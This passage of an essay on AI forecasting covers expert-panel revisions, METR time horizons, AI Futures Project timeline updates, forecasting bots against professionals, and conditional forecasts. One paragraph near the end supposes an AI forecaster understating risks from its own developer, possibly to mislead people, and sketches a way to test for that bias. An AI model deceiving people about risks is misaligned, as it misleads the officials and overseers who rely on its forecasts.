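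The same contract excludes counterexamples and disproofs. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that the equations can break down, so traders could dispute whether that counts even if the institute awards the prize. The Manifold market *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* has a simpler mistake. Its title gives the deadline as the end of 2028, but trading closes at the end of 2027, so its 24% could be a forecast for either date.

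### Short contracts on warning signs

Several of these problems are smaller for contracts that end within months. At 4% interest, a contract with even odds of paying $1 in three months is worth 49.5 cents today, so traders have no reason to act only within a very narrow range of prices. The winners can also collect their payouts.

An exchange could offer such contracts on warning signs, measurable events that would make a later catastrophe more likely. One might pay if METR's measure of task length passes a stated number of hours by the end of March. Offering a new contract every quarter would keep the deadline close. When METR published its surprising result in May 2026, the price of such a contract could have moved the same day, while the expert panel's round was still open.

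However, the people who control a warning sign could also trade on it. An employee who knows a test result could buy contracts before it is published, or profit by delaying publication past the deadline. A market in test scores also doesn't price the risk of a catastrophe. Somebody still has to judge how much a score changes that risk, perhaps with conditional questions.

Short-term contracts may also attract too few traders to give a useful price. In that case, the Good Judgment Project's results suggest using a small team of proven forecasters, since two dozen of them did better than hundreds of ordinary ones.

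## What does asking every month or quarter reveal?

Tournaments and markets let forecasters decide when to update their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute sends its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a new survey roughly once a month and plans to do so for three years. The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, publishes updates to its own forecasts about once a quarter.

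### Who answers the monthly panel

By late 2025 LEAP had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions for comparison.

Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, who responded between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The results came out on 10 November, eight weeks after the survey closed.

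LEAP opened a new round every 38 days on average between its second and tenth rounds. But each round covers a new topic, such as robotics or the economy, and LEAP did not repeat a question until the eighth. Most of its forecasts therefore go out of date just as those from a one-off survey do.

A forecast from the fourth round quickly became outdated. That round closed on 20 December 2025 and included a question about the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the round closed.

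A commenter on that report urged caution because the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would get five or more right in about one in six attempts at the test. The forecast still clearly needed revisiting, but none of the next three rounds included the question.

The ninth round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered catastrophic risks and closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the round closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models, but many panelists would probably have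 changed their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's latest report, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers the tenth round, which ended on 7 July. Like the report on the ninth round, it doesn't describe any repeated questions. The institute plans to repeat many questions eventually, but it has reported only one repeat so far.

### The first repeat, after nine months

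That question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. It used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels. A panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities.

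LEAP first asked the question in the summer of 2025 and repeated it in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | First round | Eighth round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 equals moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in the first round and level 8 in the eighth round.

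The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so new participants can't explain the rise, though they might in the AI Impacts surveys. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level.

### Anchoring or justified stability?

The 74% is weak evidence of anchoring, because someone could move 90 points of probability from "like electricity" to "like agriculture" and still be within the one-level limit.

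A better test is how far a good forecaster should have moved. Expected total movement equals p(1 − p) for a probability, and the variance of the forecast for a quantity like this one. In the eighth round, the average expert gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and the rest to lower levels, for a variance of about 1.4. Some of that variance comes from disagreement between experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's 2025 white paper, disagreement accounts for roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts across all questions, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. If that also holds here, a typical expert's forecast has a variance of about 0.7.

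Suppose the news arrives evenly until the end of 2040. Nine months is about 5% of that period, so the expected squared revision is

0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035,

and its square root is about 0.19 levels. The experts' average rise of 0.20 is almost exactly that size, and the superforecasters moved about twice as far. More movement would be justified if the past year brought an unusual amount of news, as it probably did, so the experts may still have been somewhat slow. But the small size of the change isn't evidence that they were.

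Individuals changed their forecasts much more than this. If revisions follow a bell curve and 26% of them exceed one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. The expected squared revision is then about 0.8, more than the 0.7 a typical expert should need between now and 2040. Most of these changes must have been noise, or people rethinking the question and reaching a different answer. People who stuck closely to their old numbers would not have revised them this much.

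The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't state in its report on the round whether panelists could see their earlier answers. The large individual changes suggest that many either couldn't see them or paid little attention to them. The next time it repeats a question, the institute could show a random half of the panel their old answers to test whether seeing them affects how much people change their forecasts.

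Averaging across about 200 experts removes most of the noise. A standard deviation of 0.9 leaves a standard error of about 0.06 in the average change, so the rise of 0.20 is probably real. There are far fewer superforecasters, so the apparent difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The eighth round also included an end-of-2026 forecast for what METR calls the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A new result had almost reached that forecast before the round closed.

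METR's method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, starts with people. The group pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

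ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H / t)

H is the 50% horizon, because at t = H the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The number s measures how quickly success becomes more likely as tasks get shorter. METR gets the 80% horizon by finding the t at which the same curve gives 80%.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the odds of success rise from 1 (a 50% chance) to 4 (an 80% chance) over about 2.4 halvings of task length, or by a factor of about 1.8 per halving. The model would then have a 64% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

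The time horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, not by how long an AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people timed are new to the project, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the code. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours may still be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

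A monthly panel can't get much new information from this measure, because each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR added new models on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, about once a month. In August 2026 the newest entry was still the one from 8 May, so anyone answering the same question in June and July would have had no new measurement.

### A year-end forecast almost reached in May

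The median expert expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public expected 3. Three days before the round closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours.

By November the best models could finish much longer tasks. On the 20th, METR staff published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

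The working week presumably refers to 50% success, whereas the panel forecast the horizon at 80% success. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, 40 hours becomes about 8. Extrapolating instead from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in early May, with a doubling every 3.6 months, gives almost 11 hours by 20 November. By either estimate, the 80% horizon was probably two to three times the panel's year-end forecast with six weeks of the year left. In the same round, the median expert had given an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, but the horizon may have reached that level within seven months.

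The experts weren't unusually bad at this. On 14 January 2026, when the best model's 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The working-week horizon reported in November is about equal to her 80th percentile.

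The measure has changed too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake. The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these. METR staff also reviewed evaluations that AI models had designed and judged none of them useful. A question that refers only to "METR's time horizon" could therefore mean something different each time LEAP asks it.

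The doubling time of METR's time horizon is easier to compare across versions than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An organiser could ask panelists to forecast both, so that some of their forecasts remain comparable if METR changes its tasks again.

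However, equal multiples of time horizon don't always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from models in the easy range would have overestimated how fast models would progress on longer tasks.

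### Quarterly forecasts from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project became known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to far surpassing people during 2027. On December 31, 2025, the group published a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It divides progress into automating coding, automating "research taste" (judging which experiments are worth running), and a final stage in which AI rapidly improves itself.

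The main milestone in the first stage is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons, which makes it possible to see roughly where the change came from. Kokotajlo had assumed that time horizons double every 5.5 months, and now assumed 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Starting from 1.5 hours and counting 2,000 working hours a year, a simple exponential gives these waiting times:

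| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 |
| 3 years of work, doubling every 4 months | 12.0 | 48 |
| 1 year of work, doubling every 4 months | 10.4 | 42 |

About three quarters of the reduction comes from the faster doubling. The group's full model lets growth speed up over time, so its dates are earlier and moved by less than this reduction. The doubling time changed partly because of new models and METR's new task set, and partly because the group further analyzed measurements it already had. The April revision therefore combined new evidence with a correction to the old forecast, as second rounds often do.

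The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), reported slightly earlier dates and a better model on 16 August. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. In Kokotajlo's version of the second method, programmers already work twice as fast with AI, and an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. He assumed that the extra speed, the multiplier minus one, doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028.

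This almost matched his April date, and Kokotajlo took the agreement between methods as a reason for more confidence. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Even when a careful team makes only a small revision, it could still be anchoring on its earlier forecast.

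### The November surprise

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August forecasts, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which had the fastest predicted progress.

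All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

More frequent rounds would have done little to prevent this surprise. A round in September or October would have come before METR's estimate, which the group called the biggest single influence on its new forecasts. Publishing within days, outside the quarterly schedule, did help, but the group warned that its quick modelling might contain errors. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the August forecasts were less wrong than they now seem and the November revision is too large.

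A separate check had suggested slower progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The November estimate of AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. A detailed scenario allows such checks because it gives values for intermediate dates, but the result depends on the measure. In the February grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories was enough to raise the figure from 65% to 75%.

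### Dates that moved without a change of mind

In the August update, the group also settled what its forecasts assume. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the forecasters had given the question little thought, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. From then on, all their forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible.

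A change like this can move a published number a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody slows AI down and 20% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. Her overall forecast is

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 50%.

If a forecaster started publishing only her no-slowdown figure, her published forecast would rise from 50% to 60% without any news. Readers comparing it with last quarter's number would think she had become more confident in AI progress.

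The title of AI 2027 has caused a similar confusion. In an online discussion, one author corrected a reader who thought the scenario was faster than what the authors considered most likely. For most of them, it was close to the most likely outcome but faster than their median forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than an automated coder, was 2030 when the scenario came out. A journalist who compared the title with his December 2025 forecast of early 2032 could report a delay of about five years, although his median had moved by only about two. The April revision then reversed most of that two-year shift.

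LEAP's first report also misstated one of its own results, giving the average expert's chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 as 23%. The question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose it gives the same answer whether they are 90% sure or barely sure. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording in November 2025, after critics pointed out the problem.

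### The case for slow rounds

An organiser who asks less often can ask more people. AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023, ten times as many as the 277 experts in LEAP's second round. That was enough to check whether new conferences or the mix of countries explained the change since 2022. LEAP's experts divide into professional groups of 57 to 97 people, which are too small to detect any but large differences between groups.

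Less frequent surveys also leave more time to think. LEAP's members do explain their answers, and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds. If the first and third rounds were as large as the second, that is about 400 words per person per round, spread over several questions. Someone has to read these explanations before the results come out, and a team that is also preparing next month's survey has less time to notice that a question doesn't measure what the team says it measures.

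People also get tired of answering. The 264 matched participants are about two thirds of the panel's 399 experts and superforecasters. Some of the others may have skipped just one round, but losing even 3% of members each month would leave only a third of the panel after three years. Those who stay are probably more interested in AI than those who leave. Comparing the same people's answers prevents this from creating a false trend, but the results then describe only the people who stayed.

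Noise is probably the best reason to wait longer between surveys. On the question about 2040, nine months of news justified a typical revision of about 0.19 levels, and the noise in the experts' average was about 0.06. One month of news would justify a revision only a third as large, also about 0.06, with the same amount of noise, so a monthly report on that question would describe random changes about as often as real ones.

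The evidence can be just as noisy. Metavert gives a range of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. The range is wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks at the time took people 16 hours or more. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it covers nearly ten months of progress. In the spring of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they shift when he thinks about them again. Asking him every month would pick up some of that instability along with any real changes in his view.

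Cotra had a similar experience in the summer. She decided that her prediction about AI and top mathematics journals had clearly failed, but the result was more ambiguous when she scored it for *Hurtling through 2026*. An infrequent survey would have avoided recording her first reaction.

### Where slow rounds lose

Waiting is better when a question is about 2040 and the expected monthly change is tiny. It would not have helped with the year-end forecasts, which lost most of their value within weeks. A larger sample would only have measured the same mistake more precisely, since the experts, the superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public all had medians between 3 and 3.5 hours.

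Annual surveys can do well on short-range questions. Epoch AI judged most of the AI Digest survey's median forecasts for 2025 to be good. But the best one, for FrontierMath, was accurate because the survey happened to mix answers from before and after o3's announcement, which won't reliably happen with infrequent surveys.

Fatigue is a stronger argument against long surveys than against frequent ones. LEAP's members must learn new definitions and background facts every month. Repeating five familiar questions each quarter would take them much less time and produce the series of revisions that LEAP still lacks. It would also let the panel compare its answers over time, which it can't do while it constantly changes topic.

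The AI Futures Project's record illustrates how such a series can show when forecasts change. Comparing only Kokotajlo's forecasts from the ends of 2025 and 2026 would show that he now expects automation much sooner, but not that about a year and a half of the change had happened by April and almost none happened between April and August. However, these revisions come from a few colleagues who share a model, so they don't show how opinion in the field moved.

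The differences between groups are much larger than the changes within them. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists, and a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 if it happens at all. Together, these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. A few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had put fully automated coding in mid-2028, and by November the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The definitions differ, and the November forecasts reflect six more months of news. But most of the disagreement already existed in April, when both forecasts were new, so asking either group more often would not have removed it.

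## Can AI systems keep forecasts current at low cost?

In the earlier example, a round cost $50,000 and the best interval was five months. If software could produce an equally good forecast for $50, the same formula would shorten the best interval to about five days. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas anyone can ask an AI forecaster a question immediately.

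### From a news search to a probability

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, inside a program that supplies it with news. Metaculus runs a simple version to compare with other people's bots. A news service finds and summarises recent articles, and the program sends the model this summary with the question, the resolution rules and today's date. The model is instructed to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen before it answers. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model ends its reply with a probability.

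More elaborate systems do more research and combine several forecasts. *The Corroboration Illusion*, a 2026 paper on how news affects AI forecasts, uses a model to break the question into sub-questions, write search queries and rate each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The company Cassi's system works similarly, then collects forecasts from several models and has another model read their reasoning and produce the final forecast. None of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten of its spring 2026 bot tournament, though one had in every earlier tournament.

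Some systems also keep notes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one that stores a probability with a short summary of the evidence, and the model revises both after each search. The paper also tested having the model estimate how strong each piece of evidence was and calculating the new probability with Bayes' rule, but this was less accurate than letting the model choose the new probability itself.

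### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments give bots and professional forecasters some of the same questions, and hide the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
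|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Professionals still took the top four individual places, ahead of every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

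Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On 20 August 2026, they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, the first time an AI had won, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

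Rankings in an open forecasting contest partly reflect how many questions entrants answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. This put it in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

The tie with the professionals is little evidence of how well bots update their forecasts, because Metaculus doesn't require updates in the normal FutureEval tournaments, though it does in a separate contest called Market Pulse. A bot could match the professionals on the day of the forecast and then respond badly to later events.

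### ForecastBench and its 2024 superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly gives AI systems new yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

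Forecasts of this milestone quickly went out of date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a LEAP survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecasters by 2028 and the median expert expected this by 2030. Five months later, AI had roughly caught up with the superforecasters but hadn't clearly overtaken them.

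*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, points out that the human scores come from one exercise in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and updated little. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so comparing the two sets of scores relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a commercial interest in their staying ahead, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

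Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants each market question's price from ten days before forecasts are due. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 resolved forecasts to examine how much these market prices help. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price from the day forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better, including the superforecasters and Cassi's system, which came closest.

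A system that depends on market prices could do much worse on AI risk than its ForecastBench score suggests. Copying a good price is a sensible way to answer a question, but it doesn't help on AI risk, where markets are thin or don't exist.

The same data show how quickly short-term forecasts lose accuracy. Across 3,175 questions, the ten-day-old price had a Brier score of 0.0843, about 10% worse than the 0.0767 for the price on the due date. If the newer prices were well calibrated, the expected squared revision was 0.0076, which corresponds to a typical move of almost nine percentage points. A cheap and accurate daily forecast would be valuable on questions like these.

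### Do models revise as a human crowd does?

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) introduce EVOLVECAST, a test that compares a model's forecast revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd. They chose 203 yes-or-no questions and used forecasters' comments as a sign that news had appeared. For each comment, they searched the previous week's news and kept the best-matching article, which gave 1,613 question-article pairs.

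A model forecasts using only the question, then forecasts again with a later date and a headline from the matching article. Yuan and colleagues compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's forecast instead of with the outcome. If the evidence justifies 60% and the event happens, scoring against the outcome would favor a model that said 100% over one that said 60%.

The best model agreed with the crowd only 35% of the time on whether a forecast should rise, fall or stay the same. Every model's forecasts were further from the crowd's after it read the news than before. The two larger models did worse when given the whole sequence of news items, and showing the models the crowd's current forecast didn't help.

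When Yuan and colleagues asked the models only for the direction of the change, agreement rose to almost 49% for the largest model. The headlines therefore contained useful information that the models had trouble turning into a probability.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often update too little, but their measurements may explain some of this. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which was often too coarse to record a change of three percentage points. The crowd could move by any amount, and even a tiny move counted as a change. The crowd's probabilities also went through a formula that turns a rise from 55% to 70% into one of about 8.5 percentage points if the event later happens. A model that made the same revision as the crowd would therefore appear to have moved too far.

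These models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the bots that now rival professionals use much larger ones. The crowd is an imperfect standard too, because it can be slow to react, so a model that responded correctly on the first day could look wrong.

### Newer tests of successive forecasts

Other tests have found the opposite error. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers gave a model 40 values from a series of numbers and asked it to forecast the next two. They then revealed the first of those two and asked again, which gave them two forecasts of the second. When the model raised its forecast, the actual value tended to be lower than the new forecast. This happened in all six types of series, and Bordalo and colleagues found the same pattern in individual economists.

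EVOLVECAST's small models updated too little, but today's best systems may not, because model size seems to matter. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), large models judged fairly accurately how long a change in such a series would last, while smaller ones overestimated it, as people do.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) more closely matches the task of keeping a forecast current. It collects 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles, so a model can return to a question on successive past dates and see only the news available by then. Every model was less accurate than the market's forecasts at the time. Letting models carry notes from one date to the next reduced the cost of research but didn't consistently improve the forecasts.

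Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares AI forecasts of political events with those of experts and Metaculus users. It can't show whether AI systems update well, because it has no repeated AI forecasts of the same events. The forecasts also date from different times. One company's system made its forecasts on 16 June, the experts had until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August. Differences between that system's forecasts and the Metaculus figures could therefore be due to news from the eight weeks between them.

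### A new number every day

Daily forecasts of a distant event would mostly record noise. The earlier 20% forecast about 2050 had an expected squared revision of about 0.00056 a month, or roughly 0.00002 a day. If single runs of an AI system vary as much as the human answers in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the expected squared difference between two runs is 0.005, about 270 times the daily figure. The system would have to average about 270 runs every day to make the noise as small as the expected daily revision.

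Another option is to keep the previous forecast unless something relevant has happened. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past news to AI agents and instructs them not to redo a forecast from scratch without specific new evidence. This approach reduces noise but could preserve an early mistake for months. An organiser could check for that by occasionally having the AI forecast without seeing its old answer, then comparing the two.

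Forecasts from separate runs can also contradict one another. A system might give an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 in one run and a 25% chance by 2035 in another, though the chance can't be lower by the later date. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes such contradictions as usual when people ask AI systems about related events separately. Its remedy is to have a model reconsider the forecasts together, using the evidence behind all of them.

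*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving models recent news articles sometimes made their forecasts less accurate, because the models gave too much weight to rumours or to the latest events. A system that searches for news every day has more chances to make this mistake.

### Old training data and shared errors

A language model learns from text collected up to a cut-off date, and a news search can only partly fill in what happened afterwards. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tested four AI agents on forecasting economic figures shortly before the figures were released. One, Qwen3-235B, relied on outdated starting values and sometimes got the direction of change wrong. All four missed sharp reversals. Yuan and colleagues suspect that training data also limited the models in EVOLVECAST, but they didn't test this separately.

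The cut-off causes a different problem when researchers test models on past events, because a newer model may have learned the answers in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found signs of this in some of its 568 questions and repeated its analysis on 414 that showed none.

That study also measured how similar the errors of three leading models were. Their average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. If all errors are the same size, averaging three models with that correlation leaves

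0.77 + 0.23/3 ≈ 0.85

of one model's expected squared error. Averaging ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 leaves only 0.28.

The 0.77 probably exaggerates the problem. Two perfect forecasters would give the same probability every time, so their errors would be identical even though neither had made a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) has stronger evidence, because it examines which wrong answers models give. On one set of questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

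Choosing different kinds of models helps to some extent. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations used accurate models that made different errors. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like those of other leading models.

### Distant questions and forecasts about AI itself

AI forecasters that do well on short-term questions may not do as well on long-term ones. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those that have resolved had short horizons. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved within about five months. Current kinds of AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a record on five-year questions, and running them more often won't produce one sooner.

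Officials also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious accident if a government does or doesn't require safety tests. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they were still behind top superforecasters.

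Forecasting AI progress is another known weakness. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Navier–Stokes result in September fits the earlier pattern of forecasts that were too low. A daily AI forecast might have repeated the 5% until the result came out.

An AI system might also underestimate dangers from its own developer's products or from AI in general, either because of its training or because it was trying to mislead people. None of these tests looked for such a bias, so the worry is plausible but has no evidence from forecasting yet. Averaging several models wouldn't remove a bias they shared, and forecasts of extinction can't be scored. An organiser could start with short-term questions about safety incidents, and check whether each model gives lower probabilities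 to incidents at its own developer than other models do, and whether those lower forecasts are less accurate.

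## Can a forecast be written so that it updates itself?

An AI system can renew a forecast cheaply, but people can do part of the updating in advance. An organiser can ask for a conditional forecast alongside the usual one, which is the probability a person would give if a stated event had happened. If the event happens, the organiser already has the new forecast.

The law of total probability links the two. Let E be the outcome, such as an epidemic, and C the stated event. Then

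P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C),

where P(E | C) is the probability of E if C happens. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that AI will match a top team of virologists on a difficult test by early 2026. She puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is

0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%.

If AI passes the test, the biologist's forecast rises to 1.5% without another survey, and if the deadline goes by first, it falls to 0.17%. If a new model makes a pass look 60% likely, the same formula gives about 0.97%. Instead of asking her for the 60%, an organiser could take it from a prediction market or a daily AI forecast and combine it with her two conditional answers, which probably go out of date more slowly.

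The formula also limits how much an expected event can raise a forecast. Because no term can be negative, P(E | C) can't be larger than P(E)/P(C). An event a forecaster considers 90% likely can raise her forecast by at most a ninth, and a fivefold rise is possible only if she gave the event a 20% chance or less. Conditional forecasts are therefore most useful when something happens that forecasters thought unlikely, which has often been the case with AI progress.

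### A virology test that AI passed early

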